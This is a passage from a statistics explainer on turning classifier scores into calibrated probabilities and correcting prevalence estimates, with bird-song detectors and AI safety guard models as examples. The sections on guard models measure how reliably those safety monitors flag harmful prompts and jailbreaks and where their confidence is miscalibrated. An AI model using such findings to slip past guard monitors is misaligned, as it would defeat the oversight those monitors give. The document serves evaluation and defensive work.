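Further evidence multiplies the odds again. The annotator in the earlier example marked 85% of harmful replies and 3% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 28. If the classifier flags a reply at 1% prevalence and the annotator then marks it as harmful, the probability that it is harmful rises from 8% to 71%. The increase is smaller if the annotator and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes.

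### Turning scores into probabilities

A flag discards information, because a reply just above the threshold gets the same flag as one with the highest possible score. Suppose 40 of the invented classifier's 142 flagged replies score above 0.9, and 35 of those 40 are harmful. The remaining 35 harmful replies are then among the other 102. Flags on the high-scoring replies are right 88% of the time and the rest 34% of the time, although precision over all 142 is still 49%.

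Scores keep that information, but items that a classifier scores at 0.8 may be positive far more or far less than 80% of the time. A neural network typically calculates an unbounded number for each category, called a logit, and a fixed formula converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Training makes the scores fit the training data, which may differ from the material the classifier later processes. In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers*, Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues (2025) point out that bird classifiers often learn from recordings of one bird made with a directional microphone, while field recorders pick up sound from all sides.

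To convert scores into probabilities, a researcher needs a sample of items with both a score and a reference label. The usual method is logistic regression, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling when they apply it to a classifier's output. It fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × score))

Isotonic regression is more flexible than logistic regression because it assumes only that the probability of a correct detection never falls as the score rises. Suppose the share of correct detections in five successive bands of scores, each with the same number of items, is 20%, 40%, 35%, 70% and 90%. The drop from 40% to 35% violates the assumption, so the method merges those two bands and gives both 37.5%. With few labelled items, isotonic regression tends to follow chance variation, so logistic regression is usually safer.

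### The procedure for BirdNET

*Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (Wood and Kahl) describes two proper uses of the scores. A person can review every detection down to a chosen score, or convert the scores into probabilities. *Acoustic analysis with BirdNET and (almost) no coding* (Symes, Sugai and colleagues, 2024) gives practical steps for the conversion, and the user repeats these steps for each species.

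1. The user runs BirdNET on the recordings and exports a random selection of three-second clips that covers a range of scores.
2. A person who knows all the sounds of the species listens to the clips, looks at their spectrograms, and marks each detection 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The user fits a logistic regression of these marks on the scores.
4. The user chooses a probability, such as 0.95, and solves the equation for the score at which the curve reaches it.

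Suppose the regression for a species gives a = −3 and b = 7. A detection with a score of 0.5 then has a 62% chance of being right, and one with a score of 0.9 has a 96% chance. The chance reaches 95% at a score of 0.85. Both a and b would change for another species or forest.

A threshold can also be set for the precision of all accepted detections instead of the probability that the weakest one is right. The BirdNET Team offers a function that calculates either threshold. For the invented species, the probability reaches 90% at a score of 0.74, so every detection above that score has at least a 90% chance of being right. If the scores are spread evenly, a threshold of 0.57 is enough for 90% of the accepted detections to be right. Detections just above 0.57 are right only 73% of the time, but those with higher scores bring the overall precision up to 90%. A precision target suits someone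 using the whole list, while someone acting on a single record needs the probability at that record's score.

The result also depends on how reviewers treat doubtful clips. Symes and colleagues advise marking a clip as wrong unless the reviewer is certain, because logistic regression requires yes-or-no labels. The fitted curve then gives the probability that a careful listener could confirm the bird, which may be lower than the probability that the bird was there. The estimate is also less precise when the sample is small. If a reviewer confirms 57 of 60 clips with scores near the threshold, the estimate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 98%.

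### Differences between species

Symes and colleagues warn that BirdNET may identify some species correctly at a score of 0.25 and others rarely at any score below 0.99. In *Aggregated time-series features boost species-specific differentiation of true and false positives*, Singer, Hagge and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this variation across a whole bird community. They recorded 5,760 hours of audio at 60 sites in a German beech forest and ran it through the first version of BirdNET, which reported 10.8 million detections. Singer, an experienced ornithologist, then checked up to 225 detections per species, 25 from each 0.1-wide band of scores.

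He found no correct detection for 49 of the region's 110 breeding species. For the blackbird and the chaffinch, nearly every detection he checked was right, whatever its score. For the grey-headed woodpecker, only a few were right, and those had scores close to the maximum. Singer and colleagues suggest that the chance that a detection with a given score is right depends partly on how abundant the species is, as Bayes' rule predicts. In a forest with many blackbirds, even a low-scoring blackbird detection is probably right.

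They compared several rules for accepting detections, counting how many of the 61 species with at least one correct detection reached a precision of 0.9.

| Rule | Species with precision of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.1 for every species | 10% |
| Score of at least 0.5 for every species | 26% |
| Score of at least 0.9 for every species | 48% |
| Separate threshold per species, from logistic regression | 56% |
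| Separate rule per species, using nearby detections as well | 70% |

Even with a threshold of 0.9, more than half of the species fell short of the target. Logistic regression helped but produced no threshold for 31% of the species. These figures come from a sample with roughly equal numbers of detections from each band of scores, so precision among all 10.8 million detections could be different.

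The last rule in the table also uses other detections at the same site. Of the checked woodpecker detections with scores above 0.82, 64% were right. When BirdNET had also reported the woodpecker at the same site with a score of at least 0.99 within twelve hours, 95% were right, an elevenfold increase in the odds. A high-scoring detection is evidence that a woodpecker lives at the site, which makes lower-scoring detections there more believable. But Singer and colleagues chose each rule from more than 14,000 candidates using at most 225 checked detections, so part of the improvement may come from chance patterns in the sample.

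The worldwide comparison by Funosas and colleagues also found that BirdNET's best threshold varied widely by species and depended on whether the aim was to identify individual calls or describe the bird community. They summarised performance over all thresholds as the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The area was 0.16 to 0.23 in North America, Oceania and Europe, but only 0.03 to 0.04 in Africa and Asia. A user in Africa therefore cannot use a threshold chosen in Europe to judge how far to trust a detection.

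### Measuring calibration

Scores are calibrated if items with a score of 0.7 are positive 70% of the time, and likewise for every other score. To check this with a reliability diagram, the researcher groups items by score and plots the share of positives in each group against the group's average score. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. The classifier is overconfident if positives are rarer than the scores imply, and underconfident if they are more common.

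Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between each group's score and its share of positives, weighted by group size. Studies of safety classifiers usually apply it to the classifier's confidence in its verdict, whether "safe" or "unsafe".

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a positive item and 0 for a negative one. Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE. The Brier score also reflects discrimination, the ability to tell positive items from negative ones, which ECE doesn't (*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, 2026).

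The invented table of 1,000 replies shows why calibration and discrimination need separate measures. Suppose the classifier assigns a 90% probability of harm to each reply it flags and 1% to each of the others. In fact, 49% of the flagged replies and 3.5% of the others are harmful. In the next table, "ranking" is the probability that a random harmful reply gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half.

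| Program | Ranking | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 10% for every reply | 0.50 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Invented classifier, stating 90% or 1% | 0.81 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| Invented classifier, stating 49% or 3.5% | 0.81 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Perfect classifier, stating 60% or 40% | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.160 |

The first program is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish any two replies, and recalibration cannot fix that. The last program separates harmful replies from harmless ones without error, but its stated probabilities are badly wrong. Recalibration could easily correct them by assigning a new probability to each score. For the invented classifier, using calibrated probabilities lowers the Brier score from 0.089 to 0.064 without changing which replies it flags.

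Schwinger and colleagues also found that better discrimination did not always mean better calibration in real bird classifiers. They tested four programs on eight collections of expert-labelled field recordings, leaving out BirdNET because its training data overlapped with the test recordings. They measured discrimination by average precision across thresholds and species, where 100 is perfect. AudioProtoPNet discriminated best, at 41.4, but was overconfident by an average of 4.4 percentage points. ConvNeXt discriminated worst, at 32.2, but had an ECE of only 1.1%. Perch v2 came close to the best on discrimination (39.2) and had the lowest ECE (0.9%).

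The low ECE values should be read with caution, because ECE is automatically small when calls are rare. A program that gave every species a score of zero would have an ECE equal to the species' prevalence. Perch v2's ECE was 1.4% on one collection and 22.5% on another, but lower than both for all the recordings together. Combining the collections may have lowered it by making each species rarer, since a bird from one region is absent from recordings made in most others.

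Schwinger and colleagues also tried to correct the scores. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number. Dividing by 2 turns a score of 0.99 into 0.91, but a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever the number, so temperature scaling cannot correct scores that are all too high or all too low. Platt scaling can, because it also shifts the logits. When the researchers fitted it separately for each species on the first ten minutes of a collection, average miscalibration fell in nearly every case. AudioProtoPNet's average overconfidence on one collection fell from 6.2 percentage points to almost nothing.

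Corrections fitted on other collections were less reliable. On one set of recordings, a single temperature fitted this way increased AudioProtoPNet's average underconfidence from 1.2 points to 12.4. These averages can also be small when the errors are large, because overconfidence in one range of scores cancels underconfidence in another. On one collection, AudioProtoPNet's average error was 1.1 points, but its ECE, in which errors from different ranges don't cancel, was 10.3%.

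### Why calibration depends on prevalence

Suppose a laboratory calibrates a safety classifier on a sample of replies, half harmful and half harmless, and finds that replies with a certain score are harmful 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. The odds across the whole sample were 1 to 1, so the score has a likelihood ratio of 4. In live traffic where 1% of replies are harmful, a reply with the same score has odds of 4 × 1/99 ≈ 0.04, or a 3.9% probability of being harmful.

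If the new prevalence is known, the laboratory can correct every probability without new labels for each score:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Moving from 50% to 1% prevalence subtracts 4.6 from each logit. The correction works only if harmful replies have the same distribution of scores in live traffic as in the sample, and harmless replies do too. It would fail if, for example, live traffic contained subtler kinds of harm than the sample.

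The dependence on prevalence is explicit in LLaDA-Guard, a classifier described in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026). Most language-model classifiers read a text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words, estimates how well the label "unsafe" predicts them, and does the same for "safe". The difference between the two is an estimate of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Lek and colleagues convert it into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so a developer whose traffic is mostly safe would have to correct that probability for the actual share of unsafe texts.

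### Calibration of guard models

Guard models are classifiers, usually language models, that screen users' prompts and AI models' replies. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 public benchmarks. Average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama-Guard. On replies, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for a classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark. Several guard models gave most of their labels with more than 90% confidence. Most also missed harmful content at a higher rate than they flagged harmless content, which suggests that people should be especially wary of "safe" labels given with high confidence.

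The mix of items in a benchmark can make a guard look well or badly calibrated. WildGuard's expected calibration error was 6.3% on HarmBench's prompts, all of which are harmful, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation set, where 31% of the items are harmful. The first Llama-Guard had the opposite pattern, with an error of 68.1% on HarmBench and 9.0% on OpenAI's set. A guard that leans towards "unsafe" will look well calibrated on a benchmark that contains only harmful prompts.

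An attempted correction called contextual calibration shows how strong this effect can be. It measures a guard's bias by giving it an empty input, then divides the bias out. WildGuard assigns a 99.5% probability of "safe" to a blank space, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 0.995/0.005, or 199, for every prompt. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.1% on HarmBench's prompts and rose to 58.7% on OpenAI's set. A guard that called everything unsafe with complete confidence would score 0% on HarmBench, where every prompt is labeled unsafe, and 69% on OpenAI's set. The near-zero error on HarmBench is therefore weak evidence that WildGuard's corrected probabilities are accurate.

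Temperature scaling worked better when the labelled items resembled the test items. On prompts from the WildGuardMix benchmark, the first Llama-Guard's ECE fell from 28.6% to 26.0% with a temperature fitted on another benchmark, and to 19.9% with one fitted on 100 WildGuardMix prompts. On replies, Llama-Guard3's ECE rose from 11.1% to 13.0% with a temperature fitted on another benchmark, but fell to 8.6% with one fitted on the same benchmark. Labelling 100 local items is therefore worthwhile, but an error of 19.9% is still too large to read the scores as probabilities.

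Liu and colleagues also tested WildGuard on jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Its F1 score was 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%, which they present as a sign of unreliable confidence. If both figures are right, most of this calibration error came from WildGuard being too unsure of correct verdicts. An F1 score of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot contribute more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts.

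Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the replies. The first Llama-Guard had an ECE of 10.5% on replies from Llama2 and 49.4% on replies from Solar. Each model supplied only 33 to 69 replies, which the researchers divided into 15 groups by confidence. With so few per group, even a perfectly calibrated guard would have a noticeable ECE, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

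Guards released since then are not consistently better calibrated. Lek and colleagues compared several with their own model, LLaDA-Guard. The next table gives ranking (the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity) and F1, both averaged over six benchmarks. It also gives ECE, averaged over the same six plus a set of harmless prompts.

| Guard | Ranking | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | ECE |
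|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 82.8% | 13.8% |
| WildGuard | 92.7% | 84.8% | 10.9% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7% | 84.9% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3% | 78.1% | 9.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 12.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 77.3% | 35.3% | 19.8% |

Qwen3Guard ranked texts best, but its probabilities were less accurate than those of Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 4 had a higher ECE than Llama Guard 3 and a much higher log loss (1.69 against 0.47), which heavily penalises confident mistakes. On a benchmark where half the replies are harmful, ShieldGemma 2B had a ranking score of 91% but an F1 score of 26%, because it gave most of the harmful replies scores below 0.5. A lower threshold would recover many of them without retraining.

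A guard's verdict on a reply can also depend too much on the prompt. Lek and colleagues paired 250 safe replies with a safe prompt and then with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard flagged the replies 42 percentage points more often after the unsafe prompt, and LLaDA-Guard flagged them 6 points more often. Verdicts barely changed for guards that used separate instructions for judging replies. A developer who uses Qwen3Guard should therefore expect more false alarms when an AI model answers a harmful request safely.

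Some guards write their reasoning before giving a verdict, which can make their scores useless for setting a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a reasoning guard that gave 99.8% of texts a score of almost exactly 0 or 1. Calibration cannot separate texts with identical scores, so it can assign only one probability to nearly all the flags. With false alarms limited to 1% of harmless texts, the guard kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity. A guard trained to give only the label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, and applying a single temperature to its scores reduced this to 1.5%.

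Training can improve calibration too. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that teaching guards to score paraphrases consistently also made their confidence more accurate. *UniGuard* (2026) compares versions of the same case in different formats and penalises overconfidence more than underconfidence, because a developer can send an uncertain verdict to a person, while a confident mistake is likely to pass unchecked.

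### When a flag justifies action

Even an accurate probability does not settle what to do. If a reply is harmful with probability p, ignoring it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Acting is the cheaper choice when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose a person can review a reply, and missing a harmful reply is 20 times as bad as reviewing a harmless one. Review is then justified when the probability of harm is above 1/21, or 4.8%. At 1% prevalence, a reply flagged by the invented classifier has an 8% probability of being harmful, so review is justified even though reviewers would read about 12 flagged replies for each harmful one they found.

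Suspending a user's account requires a higher probability that the flag is right, because a wrongful suspension does far more damage than a wasted review. If it is four times as harmful as failing to suspend someone who deserves it, the probability should be at least 4/5, or 80%. A flag alone gives 8%, and agreement from a reviewer like the annotator described earlier raises that to only 71%, so the company would need a second reviewer or other evidence before suspending the account.

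The same rule shows when a classifier is worth consulting. With a bar of 4.8%, the invented classifier affects the decision only if prevalence is between about 0.6% and 13%. If prevalence is lower, even flagged replies are too unlikely to be harmful to justify a review. If it is higher, even unflagged replies are likely enough to be harmful that the company should review everything.

Users often set a threshold for accepting labels without stating how they weigh false detections against missed ones. An ecologist who accepts only detections with at least a 95% chance of being right is treating a false record as 19 times as bad as a missed one. That may be sensible for a claim that a threatened species has returned to a forest. It is far too strict for choosing which clips an expert should listen to, because a false detection wastes a few seconds and a missed one could leave the species unnoticed.

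## Estimating how common something is with an imperfect classifier

When a laboratory only wants to estimate what share of a model's replies are harmful, misses and false alarms partly cancel out. Even so, the hypothetical classifier flags 14.2% of replies as harmful, while people label only 10% harmful.

The gap depends on the true rate, because harmful and harmless replies produce flags at different rates:

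flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The invented classifier's flag rate is 8% plus 0.62 times the true rate. It would flag 8% of a collection with no harmful replies, and only 39% of one in which half the replies were harmful. The flag rate matches the true rate only when both are about 21%. Changes also look smaller than they are. If safety training halved the share of harmful replies from 10% to 5%, the flag rate would fall from 14.2% to 11.1%, or by about a fifth.

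### Correcting the flag rate

Rearranging the equation gives the true rate. W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests for disease:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the invented table, the formula gives (0.142 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.062 / 0.62, or 10%. The numerator removes the flags that would appear even if nothing were harmful, and the denominator allows for misses. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the denominator is zero. The classifier then flags harmful and harmless replies at the same rate, so the flag rate contains no information about the true rate.

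The correction is bound to recover 10% here, because the flag rate and the error rates come from the same 1,000 replies. It is useful when the laboratory runs the classifier on replies that nobody has labelled. If the classifier flags 17.3% of a million new replies and its error rates are unchanged, the corrected estimate is 0.093 / 0.62, or 15%.

The corrected figure is the share of replies that people would call harmful, including those they would call harmful by mistake. To correct for the mistakes of the annotator described earlier, who has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97, the laboratory could apply the formula again to the 10%. This gives (0.10 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.97 − 1), or 8.5%.

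The method extends to more than two categories. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme scores when it rated 1,000 papers on a six-point scale. It gave about 312 papers a "weak accept" when the true number was 250. A correction that used 200 papers with known scores removed most of this bias, bringing the average estimate to 265, but the corrected count varied about five times as much between runs as the uncorrected one.

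### The margin of error

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is less than 1 for any imperfect classifier, so it magnifies every error in the numbers that go into it. Lee and colleagues use an interval that the statisticians Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. Its standard error combines three sources of uncertainty:

standard error = √(A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

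A = flag rate × (1 − flag rate) / number of items without human labels

B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of human-labelled negatives

C = true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of human-labelled positives

The full method also adds one right and one wrong label to the counts used to estimate each error rate, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

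The laboratory can easily run the classifier on enough replies to make A practically zero, but B and C remain no matter how many replies it processes. The error rates in the invented table come from 900 harmless and 100 harmful replies. With those rates, the estimate is 10% plus or minus 3.0 percentage points.

If only 1% of the replies in a collection are harmful, the margin is still 2.8 points. The interval would run from below zero to 3.8%, so the laboratory could not distinguish a true rate of 1% from a rate of zero.

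Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from specificity. The classifier flags 8.6% of replies in this collection, of which 7.9 percentage points are false alarms and 0.7 points are real. A small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can therefore be larger than the share of replies correctly flagged. If specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.92, the corrected estimate would be 2.6%, and if it were 0.91, the estimate would be slightly negative. Changing sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.60 has much less effect, moving the estimate only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

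Lee and colleagues tested the corrected interval in simulations with a judge whose sensitivity was 0.9 and specificity 0.7. They tried 21 true rates between 0 and 100%, with 1,000 judged items and 200 human-labelled ones, and repeated each setting 10,000 times. The corrected 95% interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate tested. An interval around the raw flag rate almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the bias was small.

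### Dividing human labels between positives and negatives

B and C show where more human labels would help most. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind, estimating the two error rates from this pilot, and then dividing the rest of the budget so that

negatives / positives = (1 / flag rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the invented classifier, the ratio is 3.1, which means 757 harmless replies and 243 harmful ones out of 1,000. At a true rate of 10%, the margin would be 3.0 points, compared with 3.5 for an equal split. This rule also gave shorter intervals than an equal split in their simulations.

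The rule assumes that the classifier makes few errors, so the flag rate is close to the true rate. Without that assumption, the best ratio for the invented classifier is 5.3, but the margin improves only to 2.9 points. At a true rate of 1%, no division of 1,000 labels brings the margin below about 2.7 points. It is also hard to collect a set number of harmful replies, because nobody knows which replies people will call harmful until people have read them. If one reply in ten is harmful, finding 243 harmful replies means labelling about 2,400 at random.

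### When human labels alone are better

A laboratory that can afford 1,000 human labels could skip the classifier, have people label random replies from the collection, and report the share they call harmful. If the true rate were 10%, the margin of error would be 1.9 points, compared with 3.0 for the corrected classifier estimate. If the true rate were 1%, it would be 0.6 points, compared with 2.8.

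Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a smaller margin of error than the same number of human labels used alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction gives a smaller margin at some true rates only when both exceed about 0.85. When both are 0.95, it does so for true rates between 6% and 94%. Even when both are 0.99, it narrowly fails to do so at a true rate of 1%.

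They then checked seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better reply. None of the seven was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena by estimating how often each of six models beat its opponents. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and measured its errors with human votes on 10% of the comparisons. Across 100 random splits of the data, the correction reduced the average bias for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the correct win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

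### Using the labelled sample's own rate

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the classifier's errors. If the laboratory drew the labelled replies at random from the collection, it discards a useful fact, namely that people called 100 of the 1,000 harmful. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a method in 2023, called prediction-powered inference, that keeps it:

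estimate = average automated label in the whole collection + average of (human label − automated label) in the validation sample

In the invented table, 10.0% of the human labels and 14.2% of the automated labels are "harmful", so the correction is −4.2 percentage points. If the classifier flags 15.0% of a million replies, the estimated share of harmful replies is 15.0% − 4.2% = 10.8%.

This simple form can be worse than ignoring the classifier. The invented classifier disagrees with people on 102 of 1,000 replies, which makes the average correction uncertain. The resulting margin is 2.0 points, slightly more than the 1.9 from human labels alone.

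A tuned version called PPI++ gives the automated labels a weight, so that a poor classifier has less influence. The best weight is the covariance of human and automated labels divided by the variance of the automated labels. For the invented table it is 0.46, which changes the estimate in the example from 10.8% to 10.4%. With an unlimited supply of automated labels, the squared standard error is then

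squared standard error = squared standard error from human labels alone × (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between human and automated labels. In the invented table r is 0.53, so r² is 0.28, and 1,000 human labels are worth 1,000 / 0.72, or about 1,400. A classifier in moderate agreement with people therefore saves the laboratory about 400 human labels.

Using the classifier saves very few human labels when harm is rare. At a true rate of 1%, the same classifier's correlation with human labels is only 0.22, and combining it with 1,000 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 1,050 human labels would give alone.

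The next table compares the 95% margins, in percentage points, assuming the invented classifier and unlimited automated labels. The Rogan-Gladen row uses the 900 harmless and 100 harmful replies in the invented table, and the other rows use 1,000 random replies from the collection.

| Method | True rate 10% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±3.0 | ±2.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | ±2.0 | ±1.7 |
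| Human labels alone | ±1.9 | ±0.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | ±1.6 | ±0.6 |

### Limiting the error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood to estimate the true rate, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate together, by finding the three values that make the observed labels most probable. It uses a small set of items with both human and automated labels and a large set with only automated labels.

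With few human labels, the calculation can produce implausible error rates because they happen to fit the large set well. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict each error rate to a range calculated from the human-labelled items. By default, the range contains the rate with 75% probability, given those items. For the invented table, sensitivity would have to lie between about 0.64 and 0.75, and the false-alarm rate between about 7% and 9%. The ranges widen when there are fewer labels.

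A 75% range will often exclude the true value, which biases the estimate. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for estimates that vary less from sample to sample. In their experiments, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. When they also grouped the items by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately, the reduction was up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. If squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, achieving these best-case reductions by adding human labels would take roughly 10% and 43% more of them. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

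### What each method needs from the validation sample

The Rogan-Gladen correction is the least precise method in the table of margins, but it assumes less about the validation sample. It requires only that the classifier's sensitivity and specificity be the same in the sample and the collection, so the true rates can differ. Prediction-powered inference requires the average difference between human and automated labels to be the same in both, and that difference changes with the true rate.

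Suppose the laboratory uses the invented table, in which 10% of replies are harmful, to correct the flag rate for a collection in which 1% of replies are harmful. The classifier is as accurate as before on both harmful and harmless replies, and it flags 8.6% of the collection.

| Method | What must be the same in the sample and the collection | Estimate (truth: 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | True rate | 10.0% |
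| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | Average difference between human labels and weighted automated labels | 7.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | Average difference between human and automated labels | 4.4% |
| Constrained likelihood | True rate and both error rates | 2.7% |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | Both error rates | 1.0% |

Tuning makes prediction-powered inference worse here because it gives more weight to the sample's own rate. Constrained likelihood also assumes the wrong true rate, but its limits on the error rates rule out a large change in the classifier as the explanation for the low flag rate.

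Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. They kept the true rate in the collection at 50% and varied the rate in the validation sample from 25% to 75%. Only the Rogan-Gladen estimate remained unbiased. A laboratory with a random sample from the collection should therefore prefer the tuned method, while one with an older set of labelled replies has to assume that the error rates haven't changed.

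### Checking detections in bands of scores

All these methods treat automated labels as yes or no. *All thresholds barred* instead uses the classifier's scores, without a threshold, to estimate call density, which is the share of recording windows that contain a species' call. People check some windows from every part of the score range.

1. The researcher sorts all windows by score. The lowest 50% form one band, the next 25% another, the next 12.5% another, and so on. The last band takes whatever is left.
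2. A person listens to the same number of random windows from each band and marks each one as containing the call, not containing it, or unsure.
3. The researcher multiplies the share of checked windows with the call in each band by the band's share of all windows, and adds up the results.

In the following invented example, a person checks 50 windows from each of four bands.

| Band | Share of all windows | Checked windows with the call | Contribution to call density |
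|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 50% | 1 of 50 | 1.0% |
| Second | 25% | 3 of 50 | 1.5% |
| Third | 12.5% | 10 of 50 | 2.5% |
| Highest scores | 12.5% | 40 of 50 | 10.0% |
| Total | 100% | 54 of 200 | 15.0% |

The unweighted share of checked windows, 27%, would be far too high an estimate because the person listened to so many high-scoring windows. The weighted total is about as precise as an estimate from checking 475 windows drawn at random from the whole collection.

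To get an interval, the researcher simulates many plausible values for the share in each band and calculates the total each time. The middle 90% of the totals form the interval. The researcher must add a small constant to the counts so that finding no calls in 50 windows doesn't imply that the band contains none.

This constant matters for rare species. If 50 windows from the lowest band contain no calls, a constant of 1 still adds about one percentage point to the estimated density, while a constant of 0.1 adds a tenth of a point. The researchers chose 0.1 because it worked best in tests. The intervals generally contained the true value as often as they should when the density was above 10%, but below 10% this depended on the constant.

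### Why a moderately good classifier is enough

In the banded method, the classifier only sorts the windows, and people decide how many contain the call. A worse classifier therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Even if the scores were meaningless, about the same share of windows in every band would contain the call, and the weighted total would still be right on average. The 200 checks would then give only as much precision as about 145 random ones, because half of all windows would get a quarter of the checks.

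*All thresholds barred* tests this on simulated scores and on 6.4 hours of fully annotated dawn song from Pennsylvania, covering 48 species. Google's Perch classifier ranked the recordings moderately well. Averaged over species, a window with a call had an 83% chance of scoring above one without, close to the 81% for the invented safety classifier. Ranking varied widely between species, but with a constant of 0.1 the 90% intervals were reliable whether Perch ranked a species well or poorly.

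On simulated scores, error fell steadily as the classifier improved and as people checked more windows per band. The halving bands gave smaller errors than bands of equal width once the ranking figure passed 75%. Adding bands stopped helping at about four to six. The researchers therefore recommend using four bands for a reasonably good classifier and spending any extra effort on checking more windows in each.

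They then applied the method to 17.5 hours of recordings from five sites on Hawaiʻi Island. Trained annotators had marked every call they could recognise, which gave a reference density for each species.

| Species | Annotated call density | Windows checked | Reference inside the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi | 38.0% | 200 | Yes |
| ʻŌmaʻo, a thrush | 15.5% | 200 | No, estimate slightly too high |
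| ʻUaʻu, a petrel | 0.9% | 800 | Yes |

Separate checks for the ʻamakihi at two sites also gave estimates close to the annotations. One miss in these five comparisons is not surprising, since five independent 90% intervals would all contain the truth only 59% of the time. The annotations may also contain errors, because a call that straddled two windows was counted in both, even if one part was too short for a listener to identify.

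The petrel needed four times as many checks because its calls were rare, and all the confirmed ones were in the highest band. Although no calls were found in 200 windows from the lowest band, the density there could still be as high as 1.5%. That could add 0.75 percentage points to the 0.9% total, so the narrow interval depends partly on assuming that low-scoring windows contain almost no calls.

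### Estimates for single sites

When a study covers dozens of sites and species, making 200 checks for each combination is impractical. *All thresholds barred* compares three ways to estimate density at one site using checks from the whole study.

The simplest method assumes that the share of windows containing calls in each band is the same at the site as in the whole study. It did badly at sites where the species was absent. In the invented example, if a site had no birds and all its windows fell in the lowest band, the method would still estimate a call density of 2%.

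A second method assumes that scores for windows with calls have the same distribution at every site, and that scores for windows without calls have their own distribution, also the same at every site. This extends the assumption behind the Rogan-Gladen correction to several score bands. The researcher then finds the mix of the two distributions that best matches the site's scores. The method usually estimated zero density at empty sites but often overestimated density at occupied ones. At Puʻu Lāʻau, annotators found ʻamakihi calls in 74.8% of windows, but the method estimated a density close to 100% because the site's scores closely resembled the study's scores for windows with calls.

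The third method takes the geometric mean of the other two estimates, which is the square root of their product. It gives zero whenever either estimate is zero, and at occupied sites the overestimate and the underestimate tended to offset each other. The researchers found that it worked surprisingly well, but the two errors may not be similar in size elsewhere. At Hakalau, where the ʻamakihi density was 24.1%, the simplest method gave the closest estimate.

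All three methods correctly estimated a higher ʻamakihi density at Puʻu Lāʻau than at Hakalau. For the petrel, the second and third methods reported calls at sites without petrels. The classifier had apparently learned to associate the species with the wind on the mountain tops where petrels nest, and 97.5% of windows at Mauna Kea fell in the highest band. The researchers suggest splitting that band further or checking the mountain sites separately.

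### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health emergencies

A published rate depends most on the classifier's errors when the harm is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the rates of three kinds of warning sign among ChatGPT users.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
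| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
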